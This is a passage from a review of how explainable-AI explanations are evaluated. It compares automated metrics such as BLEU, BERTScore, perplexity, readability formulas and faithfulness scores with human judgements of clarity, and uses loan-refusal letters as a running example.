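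| a revolving utilisation of 70% instead of 75% | 1 | 5 / 100 = 0.05 |

The two explanations have the same sparsity, and the second has slightly better proximity. An applicant who has never heard of revolving utilisation would find the second much less clear, but its scores would be the same even if the bank had called the feature X7. "If you were ten years younger" also has a sparsity of 1, although nobody can act on it.

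Closeness is useful for screening out a different problem, impossible advice. If the applicant is 32 and has been in her job for 14 years, "ten years younger" describes a 22-year-old with 14 years in the same job. The bank's records probably include nobody like that, so the distance to the nearest past applicants would be large.

Some other metrics that Liedeker and colleagues calculated have names that also appear in questionnaires. Their trust score measures how much closer the altered case lies to past cases with the new outcome than to cases with any other outcome, and it doesn't use anyone's reports of trust. Completeness is the share of the model's most important features, weighted by importance, that the counterfactual changes. If income has an importance of 0.6 and debt 0.4, a counterfactual that changes only debt has a completeness of 0.4, whether or not the applicant feels that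 something is missing.

### Comparing prose with a reference text

For prose explanations, researchers have borrowed metrics from machine translation and summarisation. These compare the text with a reference, usually one that a person wrote or approved. BLEU and ROUGE count shared sequences of words:

ROUGE-N = shared N-word sequences / N-word sequences in the reference

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

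In BLEU, p₁ is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of explanations shorter than the reference. Higher scores are better for both metrics.

The reference is the sentence from the first example, "The applicant already owes a good deal for someone on this income, so the bank cannot lend more." The table shows scores for three alternatives, with words counted exactly as written.

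| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with "can" instead of "cannot" | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| "We refused the loan because the application did not meet our conditions." | 0.11 | 0 |
| "Your debts are too high for what you earn." | 0.06 | 0 |

The sentence with the opposite meaning gets the best scores. The sentence that gives no reason scores higher on ROUGE than the plain, informative one because it contains "the" twice.

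Embedding metrics are designed to depend less on exact wording. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with related meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore matches each word of the explanation with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities, then does the same from the reference to the explanation, and combines the two averages. BLEURT is a neural network trained to output a score. Its training data included people's ratings of machine translations, but not ratings from readers of the explanation being scored. Both metrics should be better than exact-word metrics at matching "owes" with "debts", but they may do little to distinguish "can" from "cannot", which occur in similar contexts.

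All four metrics depend on the reference. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of causes and effects and kept at least 83 explanations of each. They note that choosing the gold standard from such texts is partly subjective. For AI decisions, the person who writes the reference also may not know what the model relied on. If the bank's network decides by postcode, a loan officer's explanation that cites debt is false, but a generated text that repeats it will get a high score.

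The same distinction arises with highlighted text, which DeYoung and colleagues also compared with passages that people had marked. On film reviews, they tested highlights from the model's attention weights (numbers that set how strongly it combines each word with the others) and from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. The attention highlights overlapped more with people's highlights than LIME's did (0.42 against 0.28) but scored lower on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.13 against 0.19).

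Overlap metrics work best for checking many texts against one accepted answer. A bank with approved standard wording for its letters could use these metrics to find letters that depart from that wording after a software update.

### Fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of the text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then:

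perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words "We refused the loan" the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 5.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely words. A low perplexity means the wording is typical of the model's training texts.

Perplexity is useful for finding garbled output, such as a repeated "because" or an unfilled template field, and it requires no reference text. But stock phrases are predictable, so a sentence that gives no reason can have a lower perplexity than one that gives a specific and unusual reason. Technical terms can also be predictable. A model trained on many banking documents may assign a high probability to "utilisation" after "revolving", even if the applicant does not know what the phrase means.

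### Disagreement within the faithfulness family

Metrics that are all supposed to measure faithfulness may disagree, as the bank's two-condition rule shows. Suppose the explanation highlights only the applicant's income. Replacing that income with a typical approved applicant's reverses the refusal, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible score. Keeping the income and replacing the debt also reverses the refusal, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible score. If the bank instead refused anyone who met either condition, the same explanation would score 0 on both metrics, which is the best sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness.

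Neither metric is wrong, because highlighting the income could mean either that the refusal depended on it, which is true under the bank's actual rule, or that it was enough for a refusal, which is false. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts can arise between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They constructed a model with four inputs that outputs 20 for the full input, and scored three feature lists for that output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each list's top two features.

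| Feature list | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list is the best on one metric. The model is not a freak either, since adding an input never lowers its output.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify what it claims, so evaluators should choose a metric according to the explanation's purpose. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and show applicants where they fell short. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the refused applicant with an approved one, divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit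 history, and names the factors with the largest shares. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

The best-known experiment on such disagreement is M4, which Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, published in 2023. They applied the same five metrics to explanations of image and text models:

- MoRF removes the most important features first and averages the drop in the model's output.
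- ABPC compares that drop with the drop from removing the least important features first.
- Infidelity works as described above.
- PScore measures how closely an explanation resembles the average explanation across several models.
- SynScore uses images with a painted patch that determines the correct label, and checks whether the explanation highlights the patch.

Faithfulness metrics agreed to varying degrees in M4, although later papers, including Liedeker and colleagues', cite it as evidence that they correlate only weakly. ABPC and PScore had a correlation of 0.58. Infidelity agreed with both, with correlations of −0.59 with PScore and −0.44 with ABPC, which are negative because lower infidelity is better. MoRF, however, correlated at only 0.29 with ABPC and at about zero with infidelity and PScore. It was also poor at distinguishing random importance scores from real explanations. On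 one image model, random scores got 0.599 on MoRF and the established method GradCAM got 0.628, while on ABPC they got 0.008 and 0.424.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tested the reliability of metrics for heatmaps, including whether a metric ranks explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next and whether different metrics agree. It found the metrics unreliable for the model it used. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics across 7,560 combinations of settings. For three methods, the ranks that different metrics gave were less scattered than random ranks in a large majority of cases, but for four others this was true in only about 27% of cases. The choice of model or dataset had no substantial effect on the amount of disagreement. The rankings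 themselves can change with the setup, according to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), which tested eight methods on six types of model.

Metrics for prose explanations have the same problem. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had language models explain their own answers and measured the faithfulness of these explanations in two ways. One was an average of three tests, such as whether the model detects that key words are missing from the question. For the other, they edited the explanation to support a different answer and checked whether the model switched to it. The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. Part of the conflict arose because Dhaini and colleagues labelled only the top quarter of the averaged scores as faithful, while the editing test had no such quota.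 The conflict is still serious for anyone who uses only one of these measures to filter explanations.

The same test can give different results when different software marks the answers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers on 10,276 examples of step-by-step reasoning by language models that had been given a hint. One classifier labelled about 83% of the reasoning as faithful and the other about 70%. They agreed on 73% of the examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please the user, kappa was 0.06, hardly better than chance.

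*DeepFaith* (2025) argues that many widely used faithfulness metrics fit a single theoretical framework, and derives from it one objective for training explanation methods. This may well produce better methods, but a common framework doesn't remove the conflicts between metrics. Shanklin and colleagues also wrote eight metrics in one general form, which preserves each metric's own ranking, including the reversals in the table above. For now, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the more practical advice to use several different metrics and report where they disagree. Klein and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the spread of a method's ranks next to the average.

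However, agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are valid. Klein and colleagues also used three complexity metrics, which are supposed to show whether a heatmap is concise and understandable. The three agreed almost perfectly, but they gave higher complexity scores to maps that highlight one compact region than to maps of scattered dots. Klein and colleagues found this counterintuitive because the compact maps looked tidier to them. They think this happens because all three formulas treat each pixel separately, so the score doesn't depend on whether the highlighted pixels form a shape.

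## When a metric can stand in for a reader's judgement

A bank that refuses thousands of loans can't ask every applicant whether the explanation was clear. Computing a score instead is sensible if the score tracks what applicants would have said. People rely on indirect measurements all the time. A doctor can read a temperature off the length of a column of liquid because physicists long ago checked how the length varies with temperature. The trouble with reading clarity off an automated metric is that researchers have rarely made the equivalent check. The argument has five steps:

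1. Perceived clarity depends on a reader and an explanation together.
2. Researchers compute an automated metric without asking that reader.
3. The score is therefore evidence about clarity only if someone has measured how it relates to readers' judgements.
4. That relation has to hold for the audience, the field and the kind of explanation in question.
5. Researchers have seldom shown that it does.

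If all five are true, a good score doesn't establish that readers find an explanation clear. The explanation may still be clear, and the metric may still be useful for something else, such as checking faithfulness.

### Clarity as a property of the text

Step 1 looks wrong to anyone who has edited bad prose. Some sentences are hard for everybody, and shorter words and sentences usually help. Readability formulas are based on this idea. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

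grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The bank's sentence "The applicant already owes a good deal for someone on this income, so the bank cannot lend more" has 18 words and 25 syllables, which gives a reading grade of 7.8. "Your DTI is too high" gets 2.9, so an eight-year-old should be able to read it. DTI is short for debt-to-income ratio, a term that loan officers know but most applicants don't.

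*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the formula researchers in this area use most, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula reached 0.37. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained it as "a very serious lung disease". People rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that widely used formulas predicted reading ease less well than word length alone did.

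Better measures of the text strengthen the objection. The five language models that Cachola and colleagues tried had correlations of 0.45 to 0.56 with the ratings. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) tested 15 traditional metrics and six model-based ones on five collections of English texts. The best language-model judge reached a rank correlation of 0.73 on one collection, though only 0.49 to 0.60 on the other four. So the text alone may predict a good deal of what readers with similar backgrounds find clear.

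But the labels in several of these collections were school levels, such as elementary, high school or graduate. Someone who calls a text "high school level" is judging which readers it would suit. Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons people gave for 90 such labels. Wording was the most common reason, but people often said a topic required background knowledge or belonged to a particular stage of education.

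The same change to a text can also help some readers more than others. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) describes a controlled study by Leroy and colleagues in which simplifying health texts raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among people with less education or limited English. The study tested understanding rather than perceived clarity, but ratings of clarity probably depend on the reader at least as much.

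### Metrics that learn from ratings

Step 2 no longer holds for every metric, because some developers train metrics on people's ratings. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings of explanations for image classifiers. One of the six questions they asked was "Is the explanation easy to understand?" They trained a neural network, the PASTA-score, to predict the most common answer for a new explanation, and tested it on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data.

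This is probably the best way to build a proxy for clarity, since it starts from what readers said. However, all the ratings came from 24 people looking at classifications of everyday pictures, such as a photograph labelled "dog". Radiologists looking at scans might answer differently, and researchers can find out only by asking them.

Trained metrics have a longer history in machine translation. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, took metrics trained on people's judgements of translated news and other general texts and tested them on biomedical abstracts, using about 25,000 new judgements from linguists with medical experience. On these abstracts, the metrics kept much less of their advantage over simple word-matching, and in some cases lost it altogether. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to the training data of one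 popular metric, COMET, raised its correlation with the linguists' judgements from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

COMET was the best metric on the biomedical texts even without the extra training. Ratings from one field can therefore be useful in another, but a developer can't assume that the metric will work as well there.

### Ratings as a noisy standard

Step 3 requires comparing the metric with readers' judgements, which are unreliable because people get tired, use the scale differently and change their minds. A low correlation between the metric and the ratings may therefore be due to noise in the ratings.

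This objection is correct, and the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability, which the intraclass correlation estimates, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between explanations. A metric that always gives the same explanation the same score has a reliability of 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a metric that tracked clarity perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.71, the square root of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.35 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.5, and the metric would account for a quarter of the variation in clarity instead of an eighth.

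Researchers can raise this ceiling by averaging over more raters. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings, the reliability of the average of k people's ratings is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| People rating each explanation | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 96 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The numbers are invented, but the first two rows are realistic. Liedeker and colleagues had about 24 ratings for each counterfactual. Agreement between individual raters was low, and the averages were more reliable, but still only modestly so. A weak correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how reliable its ratings were.

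Noise pulls correlations towards zero but doesn't reverse them, so it can't explain why one of Liedeker and colleagues' metrics correlated with ratings in opposite directions on two datasets. The formula also treats every disagreement as error. Suppose all the loan officers give "Your DTI is too high" a 5 for clarity and all the applicants give it a 1. The pooled ratings look unreliable, even though the members of each group agree. Correcting for noise would produce an estimate for an average reader who resembles neither group, so it would be better to analyse the two groups separately.

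A more radical objection is that human ratings are the wrong standard. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 55,000 forecasts of world events, each with the forecaster's written reasons. A language model scored the reasons on 60 patterns, such as whether the forecaster used past data or oversimplified, and the researchers combined these into a single score. On the forecasts that people had also rated, this score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. The raters seem to have been impressed by length. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although longer reasons did not come with more accurate forecasts.

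This is a good argument for automated scores, and it shows that ratings can be a poor measure of sound reasoning. But on a separate set of forecasts, people's ratings of helpfulness did about as well as the automated score for individual forecasts. More importantly, the researchers could compare the two measures because events later showed which forecasts were right. No later event shows whether an explanation was clear to someone, apart from that person's own report. As step 3 requires for clarity, Karvetski and colleagues also measured the link between their score and accuracy, then checked that it held on new data, where the correlation was 0.16.

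### Screening out the worst explanations

Step 4 may be stricter than necessary for a metric used only to catch bad explanations. A garbled letter is unclear to every reader, so a bank could hold back the lowest-scoring letters without checking the metric on each audience. Karvetski and colleagues' results also support this, since their score identified weak forecasters better than it identified the very best.

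Automated checks can replace a reader's judgement for some defects. Nobody needs to survey applicants before discarding an invalid counterfactual or a letter with an unfilled template field. But "We refused the loan because the application did not meet our conditions" would pass all such checks. To catch explanations that readers would dislike for less obvious reasons, a filter has to predict readers' reactions.

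Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, tried to build such a filter for feature lists. The explanations were for a model that estimates the chance that a football shot ends in a goal. People recruited for their knowledge of football rated how far they agreed with each of 1,050 explanations, with five people per explanation. The filter learned from these ratings and from computed scores for faithfulness and stability.

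Given one explanation that people had rated well and one they had rated badly, the filter ranked the pair correctly about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A version of the PASTA-score adapted to the task reached 53%. The filter did better on most of the five datasets with simulated human judgements, at 67% to 99%. The 64% may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed too much. The participants also rated agreement, which is different from clarity. A football fan can understand that the model gave little weight to the goalkeeper's position and still think the model is wrong.

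A filter this weak could still be useful. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 letters are unclear, and a filter holds back 200 letters, including 50 of the unclear ones. Then about 6% of the letters the bank sends are unclear, instead of 10%. But the bank would know this only if it had asked some applicants about both the letters it held back and the ones it sent.

### How often researchers have measured the link

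Explainable AI now has plenty of user studies, but most test an explanation on people, and few test a metric by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same explanations. Suh and colleagues found that user studies are a small part of the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues estimated that 17% of recent explainability papers at the leading machine learning conferences proposed a new metric, a larger share than included a user study. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

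Existing comparisons have mostly found weak or inconsistent links between metrics and readers' judgements. Researchers may also generalise too far from a link found in one group. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of these, 88% gave no reason for the number of participants, and 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general, though a single unqualified sentence was enough to count. Still, the papers with broad conclusions did not tend to have more participants.

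The lack of studies doesn't show that metrics fail to track clarity. Some may track it well without anyone having checked. To establish this for a particular metric, researchers would need to meet several conditions:

- The raters belong to the audience that the claim is about. For refusal letters, that means applicants and not bank staff.
- The raters answer a question about clarity, since a metric could track satisfaction instead.
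- The explanations are of the kind that the metric will score, and they range from clear to unclear. If all the letters are equally clear, even a perfect metric will show no correlation.
- Enough people rate each explanation for the averages to be reliable, and the researchers report that reliability.
- The link holds for explanations that played no part in choosing or training the metric. Someone also checks it again once developers start optimising the score, because they may find ways to raise it without making anything clearer.

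How strongly a metric must correlate with readers' ratings depends on its use. A correlation of 0.5 might be enough to compare two large batches of letters, as long as the batches don't differ in something the metric misses, such as jargon. It is not enough to judge a single letter, because knowing the letter's score narrows the likely range of its rating by only about 13%.

### Clarity as the wrong target

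Some researchers would reject this discussion because they think explanations should be judged by something other than clarity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, focus on faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge would be better off with an explanation that looked wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. People's ratings can therefore only measure plausibility.

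They extend this to tests of how well people perform. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

The argument is convincing for models that nobody understands. It is weaker for simple ones, since the engineer who wrote the bank's two-condition rule can see whether an explanation matches it. The argument also gives automated metrics an important role, because deletion tests don't depend on what people find convincing. But a faithful explanation can still be unclear, so passing those tests isn't evidence of clarity.

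Others think that explanations should be judged by whether they improve decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that studies with people should measure performance on a task, not whether users find explanations plausible or satisfying. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica Hullman criticises researchers for testing only whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) sets out the framework behind the post. The first step is to work out how much an explanation could possibly help.

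Suppose 80% of applicants would repay a loan. An officer who lends to everyone is right 80% of the time. If an ideal reasoner with the full application would be right 85% of the time, an explanation can improve on lending to everyone by at most five points. The explanation gives the ideal reasoner no new information, because the computer derived it from the application and the prediction. It can only help real officers use information they would otherwise have missed. If officers are already right 84% of the time without the explanation, they can gain at most one point, and a study would probably find no benefit however good the explanation was. Guo and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate this possible gain before running the study, and then compare officers' decisions with and without the explanation.

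They applied the framework to an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words chosen by an established explanation method raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. A gain in accuracy evidently doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, much as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

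Decisions are a better target than clarity when the reader is a loan officer or a doctor with a task to do. But an automated metric would still need a measured link to those decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing, for each task, whether short or stable explanations help, and using the metrics that pass as a cheaper complement to studies with people.

Decision quality is a worse target for explanations when the reader is the person the decision is about. One commenter on Hullman's post argued that subjecting people to a black box fails to respect them, and that an explanation might lessen the harm. The commenter also imagined a loan officer who learns that the system rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure, and who grants the loan anyway. By the system's own measure of success, the explanation has made the decision worse. Hullman agreed that a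 full account should cover cases where the measure itself is wrong. For a refused applicant, there may be no decision left to improve, but the bank still owes her a reason she can understand, so it matters whether she finds the explanation clear.

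## Automated metrics compared with lay readers' judgements

Some researchers check their automated scores against human ratings. *ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine people about how they measure the quality of explanations, and all nine said automated scores were becoming popular. One of them, an associate professor, described collecting human ratings for a small part of the data and comparing them with automated scores across the larger dataset.

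Published studies make the same comparison more formally, usually with lay raters. Only some ask the raters about clarity, so a weak or strong match between metric scores and ratings may concern another quality, such as how helpful the explanation was.

### Prose compared with a reference text

Clinciu and colleagues asked people directly about clarity. They had collected 250 descriptions of three diagrams, one of which shows that a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. A second group of 56 people then rated descriptions on two seven-point scales, one for how clear the meaning was and one for informativeness, or how relevant the information was. The researchers chose descriptions with top marks on both scales as reference texts for the metrics.

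The raters often disagreed, and the same text could seem very clear to some and very unclear to others. The researchers therefore dropped every text that had about as many low ratings as high ones, leaving 142. Even then, Krippendorff's alpha for clarity was only 0.32, far below the 0.667 minimum that Krippendorff set for tentative conclusions.

The two embedding metrics correlated best with the median clarity rating, at 0.34 for BLEURT and 0.33 for BERTScore. The versions of BLEU ranged from 0.10 to 0.24, and ROUGE reached about 0.2. Noise in the ratings partly explains these low correlations. Each text had at least three ratings, and if alpha is a fair estimate of one rater's reliability, correcting for noise would raise 0.34 to about 0.45. But dropping the contested texts and choosing the references by their ratings probably made the correlations higher than they would be on new texts.

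The best metric may also have been tracking informativeness. The table shows three of the descriptions.

| Description | Clarity | Informativeness | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake." | 7 | 7 | 0.52 |
| "The grass is getting wet." | 7 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys." | 2.5 | 6 | 0.56 |

The sentence about the grass is perfectly clear but leaves out nearly everything in its diagram, which shows how clouds, rain and a sprinkler are related. Its low BLEURT score matches its low informativeness rather than its clarity. Clinciu and colleagues suspect that BLEURT is more sensitive to informativeness, but say a larger study would be needed to show this. Ratings of informativeness and clarity had a correlation of 0.82, so a metric that tracked only informativeness would still correlate somewhat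 with clarity.

A larger comparison gave a similar result. In *e-ViL* (2021), people rated 3,566 explanations that AI models had generated for their answers about images. METEOR, a word-matching metric that can also match synonyms, and BERTScore correlated best with the ratings, but the highest correlation was 0.293. On one of the three datasets, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. METEOR's high ranking is odd, because in Clinciu and colleagues' study its correlation was 0.21 with clarity and only 0.09 with informativeness.

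A metric that performs best in one comparison may do badly in the next, but researchers still rely on such comparisons. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) used METEOR and BERTScore instead of human participants because these metrics had the highest correlation with people's judgements in earlier work. The highest correlation was weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation.

### A score that developers compete on

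HotpotQA is a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick sentences from Wikipedia to support each answer. It ranks them by a joint score, which measures how well both the answers and the sentences match those that people marked as correct. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a higher score also meant a better explanation for the reader. The study used ten real systems and five artificial ones, including one that always gave the right answer with randomly chosen sentences. Five American crowdworkers evaluated each system, 75 people in all, and each judged 25 answers. They said how much mental effort the task took and rated statements such as "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct", but none of the statements was about clarity.

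Schuff and colleagues reported Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that the metric and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Most values were below 0.5, and the researchers call the link weak. That slightly understates the better metrics, because tau is usually lower than other correlation coefficients. A tau of 0.5 means that three pairs in four are in the same order, and in typical data it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7.

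More worryingly, when Schuff and colleagues compared systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlation between the joint score and the ratings was moderately positive for early systems but later fell, and for some ratings it became negative. They explain this by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early systems with high scores may have chosen sentences that readers also found helpful. Developers then changed their systems in whatever way raised the score, so the correlation didn't have to hold for newer systems.

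A computed score can stop tracking clarity even if nobody cheats. Suppose a bank finds that a score tracks how clear applicants find its letters, and an engineer then spends a year adjusting the letters to raise the score. The bank's original check covered only the old letters, so it doesn't show that the score still tracks the clarity of the new ones.

The evidence for the decline is weak, however, because the ten real systems were spread over several years and each 12-month window contains only a few. Later systems may also have been more similar in quality, which would make them harder to rank even with a good metric.

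### Counterfactuals

Metrics for counterfactuals need no reference text, and some measure things readers can see, such as the number of changes. Liedeker and colleagues tested seven: sparsity, proximity, closeness, completeness, the computed trust score, diversity and the oracle score. Diversity is high when the changed features are unrelated to one another, and the oracle score is high when two separately trained models are confident of the new outcome.

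The study used 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, chosen to cover a wide range of metric scores. Each of 167 online participants rated 12 of them, judging whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

The question about understandability comes close to measuring perceived clarity, but answers to all five questions were correlated. A single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of the variation, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five ratings into one quality score. The study is therefore less informative about clarity, since someone who liked a counterfactual probably rated it highly on every question.

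Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality, at 0.307. This correlation would remain significant after correcting for the seven metrics tested, but the trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

These averages conceal large differences between the datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with ratings of detail, satisfaction and overall quality (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). No correlation was significant for heart disease. A developer who reduced diversity because of the mushroom ratings would therefore be changing it in the wrong direction for obesity.

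Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. Their answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating, and they don't mention whether they flipped the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people preferred the opposite in both cases, and counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings. Either way, the relationship between diversity and the ratings reverses from one dataset to the other.

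The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics, 127 in all. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. Average R² was negative for every type of prediction model that worked reliably, from −0.47 for the best to −1.87 for the worst. Satisfaction with the heart disease explanations was a partial exception. For these ratings, the best type of model had a positive R² for 95 of the 127 combinations, with a high of 0.33 using three metrics. That high is likely to be partly luck because it is the best of 127 attempts, and using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

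This is weaker evidence against combining metrics than it seems. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, each model learned from at most 24 examples, which is too few to find any but the simplest patterns. The samples were also small for detecting correlations. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within one dataset, so it could easily have missed weaker ones. With all 85 counterfactuals pooled, it had the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric good enough to replace people's judgements would have shown a large effect. That is a fair argument for a bank that wants to stop asking applicants for their judgements, but a weaker correlation could still help it compare large batches of letters.

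### Faithfulness and what readers can predict

People can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so their ratings are a poor test of faithfulness metrics. Researchers can instead test whether people predict a model's behaviour better when its explanations are more faithful. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes a measure based on such predictions. Participants study images with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict its outputs for new images. The researchers divide the participants' accuracy by a baseline accuracy to measure the explanation method's usefulness.

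Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, report that earlier work found no clear link between faithfulness metrics and the accuracy of people's predictions, and that on some datasets more faithful explanations went with worse predictions. They point out that this work compared different explanation methods, whose heatmaps also differ in appearance and complexity. People can also often guess, without an explanation, what a model will recognise in an ordinary picture.

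Baer and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems. They showed 200 online participants wavy curves that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and the rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more.

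The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew the right explanation and could control how faithful the heatmap was. One group saw heatmaps centred on the deciding stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area was right. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Overlap with the deciding stretch | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
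|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was significantly lower at 70% than at 85%, and lower at both 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the true loss could have been anywhere from zero to about 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which further errors no longer matter. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

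Faithfulness therefore mattered, but full faithfulness was not enough, because a heatmap shows where to look without explaining what to look for. In the group with the best heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas when asked what pattern the AI used.

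Perceived understanding fell less sharply than accuracy as the heatmaps became less faithful. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group's accuracy was barely above chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully faithful, and the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise. The researchers didn't ask whether the heatmaps were clear.

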